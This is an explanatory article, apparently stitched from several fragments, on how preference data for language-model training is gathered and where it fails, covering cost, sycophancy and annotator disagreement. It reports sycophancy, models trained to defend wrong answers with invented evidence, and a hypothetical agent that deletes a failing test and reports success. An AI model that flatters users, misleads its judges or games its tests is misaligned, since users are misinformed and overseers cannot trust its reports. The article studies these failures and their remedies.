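Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and using better models to write the answers brought no improvement. Ai2 suspects that nearly all the answers had become good, so the answers in each pair differed too little. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse solved the problem. About 70% of the large gain from combining the two sources comes from a single reasoning benchmark, BigBench Hard, so the gain is less general than it looks.

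These results help explain why Ai2 could manage without human labels. When one answer is much worse than the other, almost any judge will label the pair correctly, and so will a rule that prefers the larger model's answer. Human judgement helps most when two good answers differ in tone or emphasis, but Ai2's recipe favours pairs with a much wider gap. The recipe shows that easy comparisons can produce a capable model, but not how much harder ones would have improved the model.

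DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test with an AI judge, from 42.2 to 69.7, and its score on the MATH benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, then raised the MATH score to 93.4 but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 59.8. In that stage, programs checked math and code answers and whether responses followed exact instructions, while an existing Qwen3 32B model scored chat answers from 0 to 1. Ai2 did not train a reward model on comparisons for this stage.

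The recipe also had the side effect of making Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users even at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the size-rule pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so a judge that reads the answers may give some protection. Human labels might not have prevented the problem, since Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that annotators introduce.

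People did compare whole models during Olmo 3's development. Ai2's staff tried out candidate versions in informal "vibe tests" and used the results to help choose which to keep. In one case, they considered limiting the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair. Without a limit, a fifth of the pairs had a preferred answer more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on them became wordy. With a limit of 100 tokens, the model scored lower on some benchmarks, but the testers almost always preferred it, and Ai2 gave their preference more weight than the benchmark scores. A few human judgements therefore affected the style of every answer, although no person had labelled the pairs.

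### What is known about larger developers

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the main documented case of a large company still using human comparisons. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert describes NVIDIA's approach as online RLHF that mixes human preference data from the labelling company Scale AI with feedback from language models. His examples include Nemotron Nano 3 and the Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. NVIDIA has also released some of its human data. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, extends HelpSteer2 to more tasks and languages, and Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for training models.

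The table compares the recipes on the three points that matter here.

| Recipe | Pairs | Who or what labels them | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 271,409 | Mostly GPT-4o, through ratings | Trained for a comparison with PPO and to start a network in the last stage |
| SmolLM3 | Tülu 3's, plus new ones for reasoning | GPT-4o for the old pairs, model size for the new | None |
| Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 | Model size | None for DPO; an existing model scores chat later |
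| Olmo 3 Instruct | About 260,000 | Model size and a GPT judge | None for DPO; an existing model scores chat later |
| Nemotron (as Lambert describes it) | Human and AI feedback | Annotators and language models | Implied by online RLHF |

Lambert gives only partial information about other large developers. He reports that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, but says nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

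He also describes a technique that needs no pairs, *on-policy distillation*, as part of a recent trend towards distillation in leading models. The examples he gives of that trend are Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities can serve as the reward for that token:

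$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here *y*ₜ is the token the student wrote, *h*ₜ is the prompt with the text so far, π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 20%, the reward is −1.39. A thousand-token answer yields a thousand rewards, while a choice between two such answers yields at most one bit of information.

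The student also gets feedback on its own text, which was one of the main arguments for collecting fresh comparisons. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from several specialist teachers, so that separate teams could each build an expert in one area and then combine the experts' skills in one model.

A developer can use a single model as both student and teacher if the teacher gets extra information. The software company Cursor did this for its coding model Composer 2.5, which it built on the open model Kimi K2.5. In Lambert's simplified account, a model checks the student's attempt against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. Training then makes the student more likely to write what it would have written with the hint. The list of bugs replaces annotators' preferences and is used alongside other training signals, such as whether the code is correct.

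Distillation removes human comparisons only from the stage that uses it, because the teacher model, like an AI judge, may have been trained on such comparisons.

### What labels cost

Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3's 271,409 pairs at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per pair. GPT-4o typically gave 16 ratings per prompt, so each rating cost about a quarter of a cent. At Lambert's prices, human comparisons for the same pairs would have cost between $270,000 and $2.7 million.

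In Ai2's tests, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 labeled pairs, though mathematics scores kept improving for longer. Human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which most university groups can't afford but a company that trains the largest models can. Price alone can therefore explain why small teams use AI labels, but it explains less about the choices of large ones.

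Human comparisons are hard to arrange as well as expensive. Labelling companies have a limited supply of skilled people, and Lambert reports that they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. They also need detailed instructions and a working training pipeline before the first weekly batch arrives, because comparisons of an outdated model's responses soon lose their value. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal action. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that they never used to train a final model.

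The contracts' standard terms also often forbid buyers from publishing the data, and Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers who want to publish everything therefore have a strong reason to use AI labels, whatever the labels' quality. This makes published recipes a skewed sample, and counting them would exaggerate how far the field has moved away from human comparisons. They still show that a model can reach their level of performance without new human comparisons.

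How well Olmo 3.1 Instruct compares with other models depends on the task. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 57.9, against 21.3 for Qwen3 32B without its reasoning mode. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, it scored 59.8, against 67.9 for the same Qwen model and 84.3 for the later Qwen3 VL 32B. The models differ in far more than their preference data, so the gap in chat can't be attributed to missing human labels. Still, Olmo 3's results don't show that a developer can match the best chat models without those labels.

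Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He is well placed to hear this, and as the first author of *Tulu 3*, whose recipe used AI labels, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of human ones. But his account is testimony that names no laboratory and gives no measurements, and he notes that AI labels perform about as well in academic work. He suggests that human data may give finer control over a model's personality or its behavior in a product, but says that nobody has studied this. If that is the advantage, benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning would not show it.

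Developers also pay people for work other than comparing answers. According to Lambert, this is mainly writing the prompts that determine what a model practises and producing tasks at the edge of what models can do. He thinks models have largely replaced people for writing ordinary answers, because few human writers can match their quality at scale. He gives no figures for how developers divide their spending among these kinds of work.

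### Comparisons from users

A company with a popular product can get human comparisons without hiring people to make them. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets visitors choose between the answers of two models or declare a tie. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that developers of such products use people's selections for RLHF. But companies may use these choices only to evaluate their models, so a company that shows users two answers isn't necessarily training on their choices.

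Users who choose between two answers know what they wanted when they asked, while a hired annotator has to guess. But users have no duty to read the answers carefully. Lambert gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT in which the two answers were so close in content that the company would have learned little from his choice. A company also can't check users the way it usually checks annotators, because it can't insert test questions with known answers into someone's private conversation.

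Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users. The company takes the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is usually better. Let μ be the share of pairs in which a fully attentive user would choose A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always reads both answers. The chance that the user chooses A is then

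$$P(\text{A})=\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

If μ is 74%, an attentive user chooses A 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they choose A. Over 50 comparisons, a random clicker's share has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the company can usually tell attentive users from random clickers but will often misjudge the users in between. It then trains with DPO on the labels from the highest-scoring users.

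Cai and Li tested this with simulated users, typically 400 with 50 labels each. They used a reward model to make the choices of an attentive user, then replaced some with random choices to imitate carelessness. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the model it started from. The last column shows the results when the researchers filtered by the users' true attentiveness, which a real company could not know.

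| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All labels | Filtered labels | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter can tell careful users from careless ones when one model is clearly better, but not when the models are equal, because both groups then choose A equally often. This limits what the method can add to the recipes of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. At a μ of 98%, a developer could label every pair by model size, without asking users, and agree with an attentive user almost every time. Users' judgements are most useful when the models are closely matched, but their choices then give the filter little evidence of who is careful.

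The simulation also assumes that a user who often chooses the weaker model's answers isn't paying attention. A real user might read closely and still prefer those answers because they are shorter or plainer. The filter would give that person a low score for attentiveness and might discard their labels. Cai and Li did not test the method on real users, so nobody yet knows how many careful readers it would remove.

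## Where do human comparisons mislead or say too little?

The simulated users in Cai and Li's test chose the better answer whenever they paid attention. Real annotators can read both answers closely and still pick the worse one, because its layout is nicer or because they believe a false claim they can't check. The label records which answer they chose but not their reason.

### Layout, confidence and other surface features

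*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features that annotators reward without choosing candidates in advance. The researchers converted each answer in a pair to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference with about four of 32 recurring features, and a language model put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant. They left out questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

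The table shows some of the effects they found.

| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena voters | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
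| Reddit users | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Many of these preferences are reasonable. A list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a direct answer is usually more useful than a hedge. But hedging is right when the model lacks the information to answer, and a model may learn never to hedge. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on Anthropic's data made models more overconfident.

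The features also may not be what annotators cared about. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the last row. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A model could still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

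Length alone may matter less than is often assumed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. Refusing also made little difference, unlike in Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena voters don't seem to favour polite answers, while the annotators of two other datasets do. Because biases differ between datasets, a developer has to examine the dataset at hand and can't just correct for a standard list. Lambert adds prefix bias, which is easy to overlook and occurs when the opening of an answer influences the choice too much.

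Developers can correct for surface features once they have found them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that control for length in the reward or combine several reward models. With DPO, the labels are just as biased, but there is no separate reward to adjust, so developers must change the loss or the pairs instead, as Ai2 did with length-normalized DPO and its 100-token limit.

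Correcting misleading pairs can work well. In many of the Arena pairs with a refusal, one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The method requires someone to decide that the voters were wrong. The corrected pairs could also be used for DPO, although the researchers tested only a reward model.

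Developers who use comparisons only for evaluation face the same problem. When Movva and colleagues swapped such labels before calculating Arena's ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of the time.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user asked "Are you sure?", for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether human comparisons contributed, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features.

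The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful answers.

A user's beliefs can also be correct, and then a good assistant should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched people's on about 92% of test items. The table gives the share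 of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by rewarding agreement in general. That seems right for Community Alignment and, to a lesser extent, for Anthropic's data. Arena differs, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly in a category where the user was wrong. The measured preferences for agreement are unadjusted, so other qualities that often accompany agreement may explain part of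 them.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice, where flattery may do particular harm. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Some of the answer pairs came from UltraFeedback, so they were labeled by AI.

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the trained model. In Anthropic's pairs where one answer was more agreeable, that answer won about 59% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, the ideal DPO policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35. RLHF with the same β has the same ideal policy, so it would amplify the preference just as much.

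Replacing human labellers may not prevent sycophancy either. Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs that no person had labelled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another possible source in the rubrics that AI judges use. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. They had picked these values because they expected them to favour sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

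Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points, more than the rubrics had. Better comparisons might make a model more resistant to such profiles, but the study did not test this.

Having someone other than the prompt's writer choose between the answers might reduce sycophancy. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether it would. This is hard to do in a live conversation, which can't continue until that person chooses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it contains enough cases where the user needs correcting.

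Sharma and colleagues tested a remedy that relies on a reward model. They began each conversation with a user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing, then had the reward model for Claude 2 score the answers. The answers it ranked highest were less sycophantic than those it chose without the request. A developer using DPO could relabel the pairs with such a reward model, but DPO doesn't otherwise need one.

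### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

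OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the users' clicks had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

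The added feedback therefore consisted of labels on single answers, as in KTO, rather than pairwise comparisons. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was based on, so we can't tell from this episode whether comparisons encouraged the sycophancy or restrained it. The episode does show that switching from pairs to single ratings isn't enough to avoid sycophancy.

Comparisons may have played a part in the testing. OpenAI tests new versions on a small number of users and tracks their clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they use the product. In these tests, users seemed to like the update. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

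By Sunday 27 April, the company knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases.

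The expert testers and the users were both human judges, but they judged different things. A user decides whether an answer is pleasing now, while an expert tester can ask whether the same behaviour would be good for millions of people over months. More comparisons from users would have measured more precisely how pleasing the answers were. A direct method would not have solved the problem either, because it would have learned from the same approval. Unless other training data counterbalanced the users' clicks, it would also have lacked anything like the primary signal that OpenAI credits with restraining sycophancy.

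### Answers that people cannot check

People who want a correct answer can still choose a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one that corrected the misconception and explained the error, and one that argued for it persuasively. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so they did not choose the false answer because it agreed with something they had said. The Claude 2 reward model, trained partly on human choices, scored the false answer above the correction for almost half of the hardest misconceptions.

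In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes this worse. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes per question and ten per program to judge whether individual answers were correct. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

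| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Errors by the judges | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model fitted to Arena comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model fitted to judgements of answers and their supporting arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

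The models' actual accuracy barely improved with training, but they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's program had passed 58.3%. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

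Only the first row involves training on human comparisons. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed two tests, to imitate the simple checks people wrote. The third row is therefore evidence about a weak automatic check.

The results are also disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They describe their evidence as partial and do not question the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Until someone repeats the full study with corrected code, the original results are weak evidence that ordinary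 RLHF makes models more deceptive.

The evidence on how the judges performed before the disputed training is more secure. They misjudged over 40% of the answers about passages, while guessing would have got 50% wrong. They did so poorly because they had only three minutes for a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. An annotator who compares two long reports in a few minutes is similarly short of time.

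The problem is greater when a model does a long task, because the annotator may see only part of what it did (partial observability). Suppose two coding agents try to repair a program. The first fixes most of it and reports that one test still fails. The second deletes the failing test and reports that all tests pass. An annotator who reads only the reports will prefer the second. If annotators check the full record and notice the deletion in 30% of cases, they still prefer the second agent 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of deleting the test rather than reporting the failure by about 4,800. More labels of the same kind would not help, but showing annotators which files each agent changed could reverse the result.

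The best-supported remedy is to let people check the responses they judge, as annotators did with search engines and other tools in the Skywork experiments. Experts can help because they are better able to check, but they need time as well as knowledge. In Wen and colleagues' study, the judges were experienced in Python and could run the code, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF.

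Language models can help annotators by criticizing an answer, writing tests for it or arguing the opposing side. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely evaluated this help on subtle, misleading errors, where annotators need it most. Zhong and colleagues describe methods that add machine-written critiques of both answers in a comparison to the reward model's training data. The reward model could then learn from mistaken critiques as well as accurate ones.

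Automatic checks avoid the problem if they cover enough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people much less often. That result came from the same disputed code, but it fits the wider success of verifiable rewards. The two-test reward didn't avoid the problem because it checked too little.

Dropping the reward model may reduce this problem somewhat. During PPO, a model can discover ways to be convincing that no annotator has seen, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't try out new answers. A model trained with DPO can still learn persuasive errors from the preferred answers, and it can take a tendency further than any example, as happened with bold headings. The advantage also shrinks if the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers, because people then reward new ways of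 convincing them in each round. Wen and colleagues used only PPO, so they did not measure the difference.

### What a single label leaves open

Even when an annotator makes a sound choice, the label doesn't record the reason for it. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer tells the user to see a doctor now, and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. Another politely recommends a doctor and says the user will surely feel better soon. Suppose an annotator prefers the second. The table shows how different reasons for that choice would apply when the next user asks which illnesses cause tiredness.

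| Possible reason for the choice | What it implies for the next answer |
|---|---|
| The list of illnesses was frightening | Avoid naming serious illnesses |
| The illnesses were speculation from two symptoms | Name them, since this user asked for possible causes |
| The tone was kinder | Name them gently |
| The promise of recovery was comforting | Promise recovery, whether or not it is likely |

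Every row fits the label equally well, so more pairs help only if they separate the reasons. A thousand pairs in which the gentle answer also promises recovery would not distinguish the third row from the fourth, but a few in which people prefer a gentle answer without that promise to a gentle answer with it would begin to separate them.

Researchers can ask a language model to work out afterwards why a person chose one answer over another. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) showed GPT-4o 18,319 choices and asked why the user had made each one, which produced 4,469 different preferences. But a plausible reason is easy to find for either choice. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) had a model suggest criteria that would favour the first answer in a pair and others that would favour the second.

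Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, which gives a partial check on such guesses. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four or so features that Movva and colleagues' method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from those absent in the pair. The method therefore often finds something the annotator had in mind, but it also often misses the stated reason. The explanations may be incomplete too, since people are often poor at describing why they chose something.

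A more direct remedy is to ask annotators which features mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone gathering mushrooms. If they prefer one because of its colour and shape, they probably don't care about its weight, so explaining one choice gives information about all three features. For long solutions, people can judge individual steps. Zhong and colleagues cite PRM800K, a large dataset of such judgements, but consider this labelling expensive and hard to scale. Reasons also don't guarantee a better model. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, bare verdicts worked better overall than written justifications.

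A preference label also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the annotator may choose the clearer one, and DPO will then train the model to favour clear instructions for a dangerous dose. Pairs of poor answers can still be useful, as Geng and colleagues showed, but only when the difference between them points towards something better. Arena lets voters report that neither answer is good enough by marking a tie as "both bad". The subjective leaderboard excluded these votes, which made sense for a study of preferences between usable answers. A developer could use them without a reward model by training with KTO and labelling both answers as undesirable.

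Rare situations are harder to cover. If one request in 20,000 comes from someone in a medical emergency, a dataset of 100,000 pairs will contain about five such requests. If each label has a 10% chance of being incorrect, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five is wrong. The ordinary losses for reward models and DPO give these pairs no extra weight. Developers can write extra prompts for the rare cases they foresee, have experts label them and give them more weight. For cases nobody foresaw, the model has to generalize from other pairs, and it may have learned the wrong reason why one response was preferred in those.

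Buyl and colleagues argue that labels remain ambiguous whatever the training algorithm, including DPO and KTO. Dropping the reward model may still make that ambiguity harder to manage. A developer can test a separate reward model before training the policy, for instance by adding a promise of recovery to an answer and checking whether its score rises. With DPO, the scores come from the policy itself, so the developer can run this test only once training has begun to change the policy. Razin and colleagues found that those scores also generalize less well to new wording than a separate reward model's do, so passing the test with one phrasing is weaker evidence about others.

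## What happens when annotators disagree?

Two people can read the same answers with equal care and choose differently because they want different things. Training normally pools their choices without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but isn't given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the main example. Their instructions can be another, as in Anthropic's data, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harm.

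### How much people disagree, and who they are

Broukhim and colleagues found that a single rating of a written answer had a reliability of 0.24, meaning that differences between the answers explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Averaging the ratings of about nine raters raised the reliability to 0.74. The study covered only harmless topics, so ratings of contested answers may well be less reliable.

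Annotators can disagree even when their average rating is reliable. Averaging treats both careless mistakes and settled differences in taste as noise, and with enough raters, even an evenly divided public produces a stable average. To tell mistakes from differences in taste, a developer has to ask the same people more than once.

Whether annotators read or hear the answers can even be hidden context. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read the answers and another hear them read aloud. On average, the two groups rated the same answer highest for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what we would expect by chance, although noise in the ratings accounts for some of the mismatch.

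Later collections recruited more widely than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and each person rated the answers in their own conversations. Community Alignment drew its annotators from five countries. Broukhim and colleagues took their conversations from PRISM, but their own 94 raters all came from a recruitment company's US pool. Wider recruitment changes whose preferences enter the data, but the developer still has to decide how to combine them.

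### A cycle that no score can fit

Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators can each be consistent even though two of them prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The comparisons record this cycle, but a single score per answer can't represent it, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. DPO's implicit reward is also a single score per answer, so it has the same limit.

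If each pair appears equally often in the dataset, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is 67% to 33%, and DPO leaves the policy the same as the reference model.

Now suppose the annotators' preferences stay the same, but the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The best-fitting scores put A 0.59 above B, with C halfway between. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal DPO model answers A about 95% of the time, even though most annotators prefer C to A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the same effect. When no set of scores fits every pair, the fit is less accurate on pairs that are rarely compared.

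The example shows that pooling can create cycles, but not how common they are among real annotators. Disagreement causes trouble without them too.

### Sixty people against forty

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

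A case with 100 people shows where the loss comes from. Sixty slightly prefer answer A and gain 1 each if they get it, while forty strongly prefer answer B and gain 5 each. Answer B gives a total benefit of 200 and answer A only 60, but if everyone picks their favourite, the labels favour A by 60 to 40.

Under the formula that links shares to margins, the optimal policy for both DPO and RLHF has odds of A equal to the reference model's odds times the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of the votes favor A, the reference model is even, and β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or 57.7, so the policy picks A about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would pick A 60% of the time, which matches the votes.

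The labels rank the wrong answer above B because they record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, no value of β would rank B first. The training objective then turns a 60% majority for the wrong answer into near certainty that the model will choose it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the objective distorts preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Apart from the effect of β, the policy inherits the reference model's preferences. If the reference model favours B by nine to one, the trained policy picks A only 14% of the time, even with β = 1. Such imbalances are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to the same prompt from a reference model, its relative preference for one of them was usually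 close to 0% or 100%. They suspect differences in answer length are partly responsible.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, at least among answers that are plausible under the reference model. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and the model's predictions of its own text became less certain.

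Matching the votes is a reasonable goal when a user asks for a drink and people are divided between tea and coffee. It is a poor goal for questions of fact, where a model shouldn't give the wrong answer 40% of the time because 40% of annotators believe it. Matching the votes also can't correct errors in the labels, and in the example, a model that does so still gives the less beneficial answer more often.

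The labels would partly reflect how strong preferences are if people with weak preferences chose less consistently. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the gains as scores. The sixty then choose A only 73% of the time, while the forty choose B more than 99% of the time. A's overall share drops to 44%, and B wins.

A majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with more at stake. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a case in which 70 of 100 people mildly prefer A and choose it 73% of the time. Their choices alone give A 51% of the votes, so A wins however much the other 30 would lose. The paper also shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the usual fitting method gives the least weight to the people who choose most consistently, who may be those with the most at stake.

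Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, which counts only whether the reward model ranks a pair the way the annotator did. In a test with simulated people based on real ones, the resulting reward model disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual loss. Their proof assumes that people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average. In the 60–40 case they don't, because the strong feelings are all on one side, so this method would also choose A.

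### What theory says about pooled comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that, if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, the usual training fits scores that rank the answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The middle column below gives each answer's average share.

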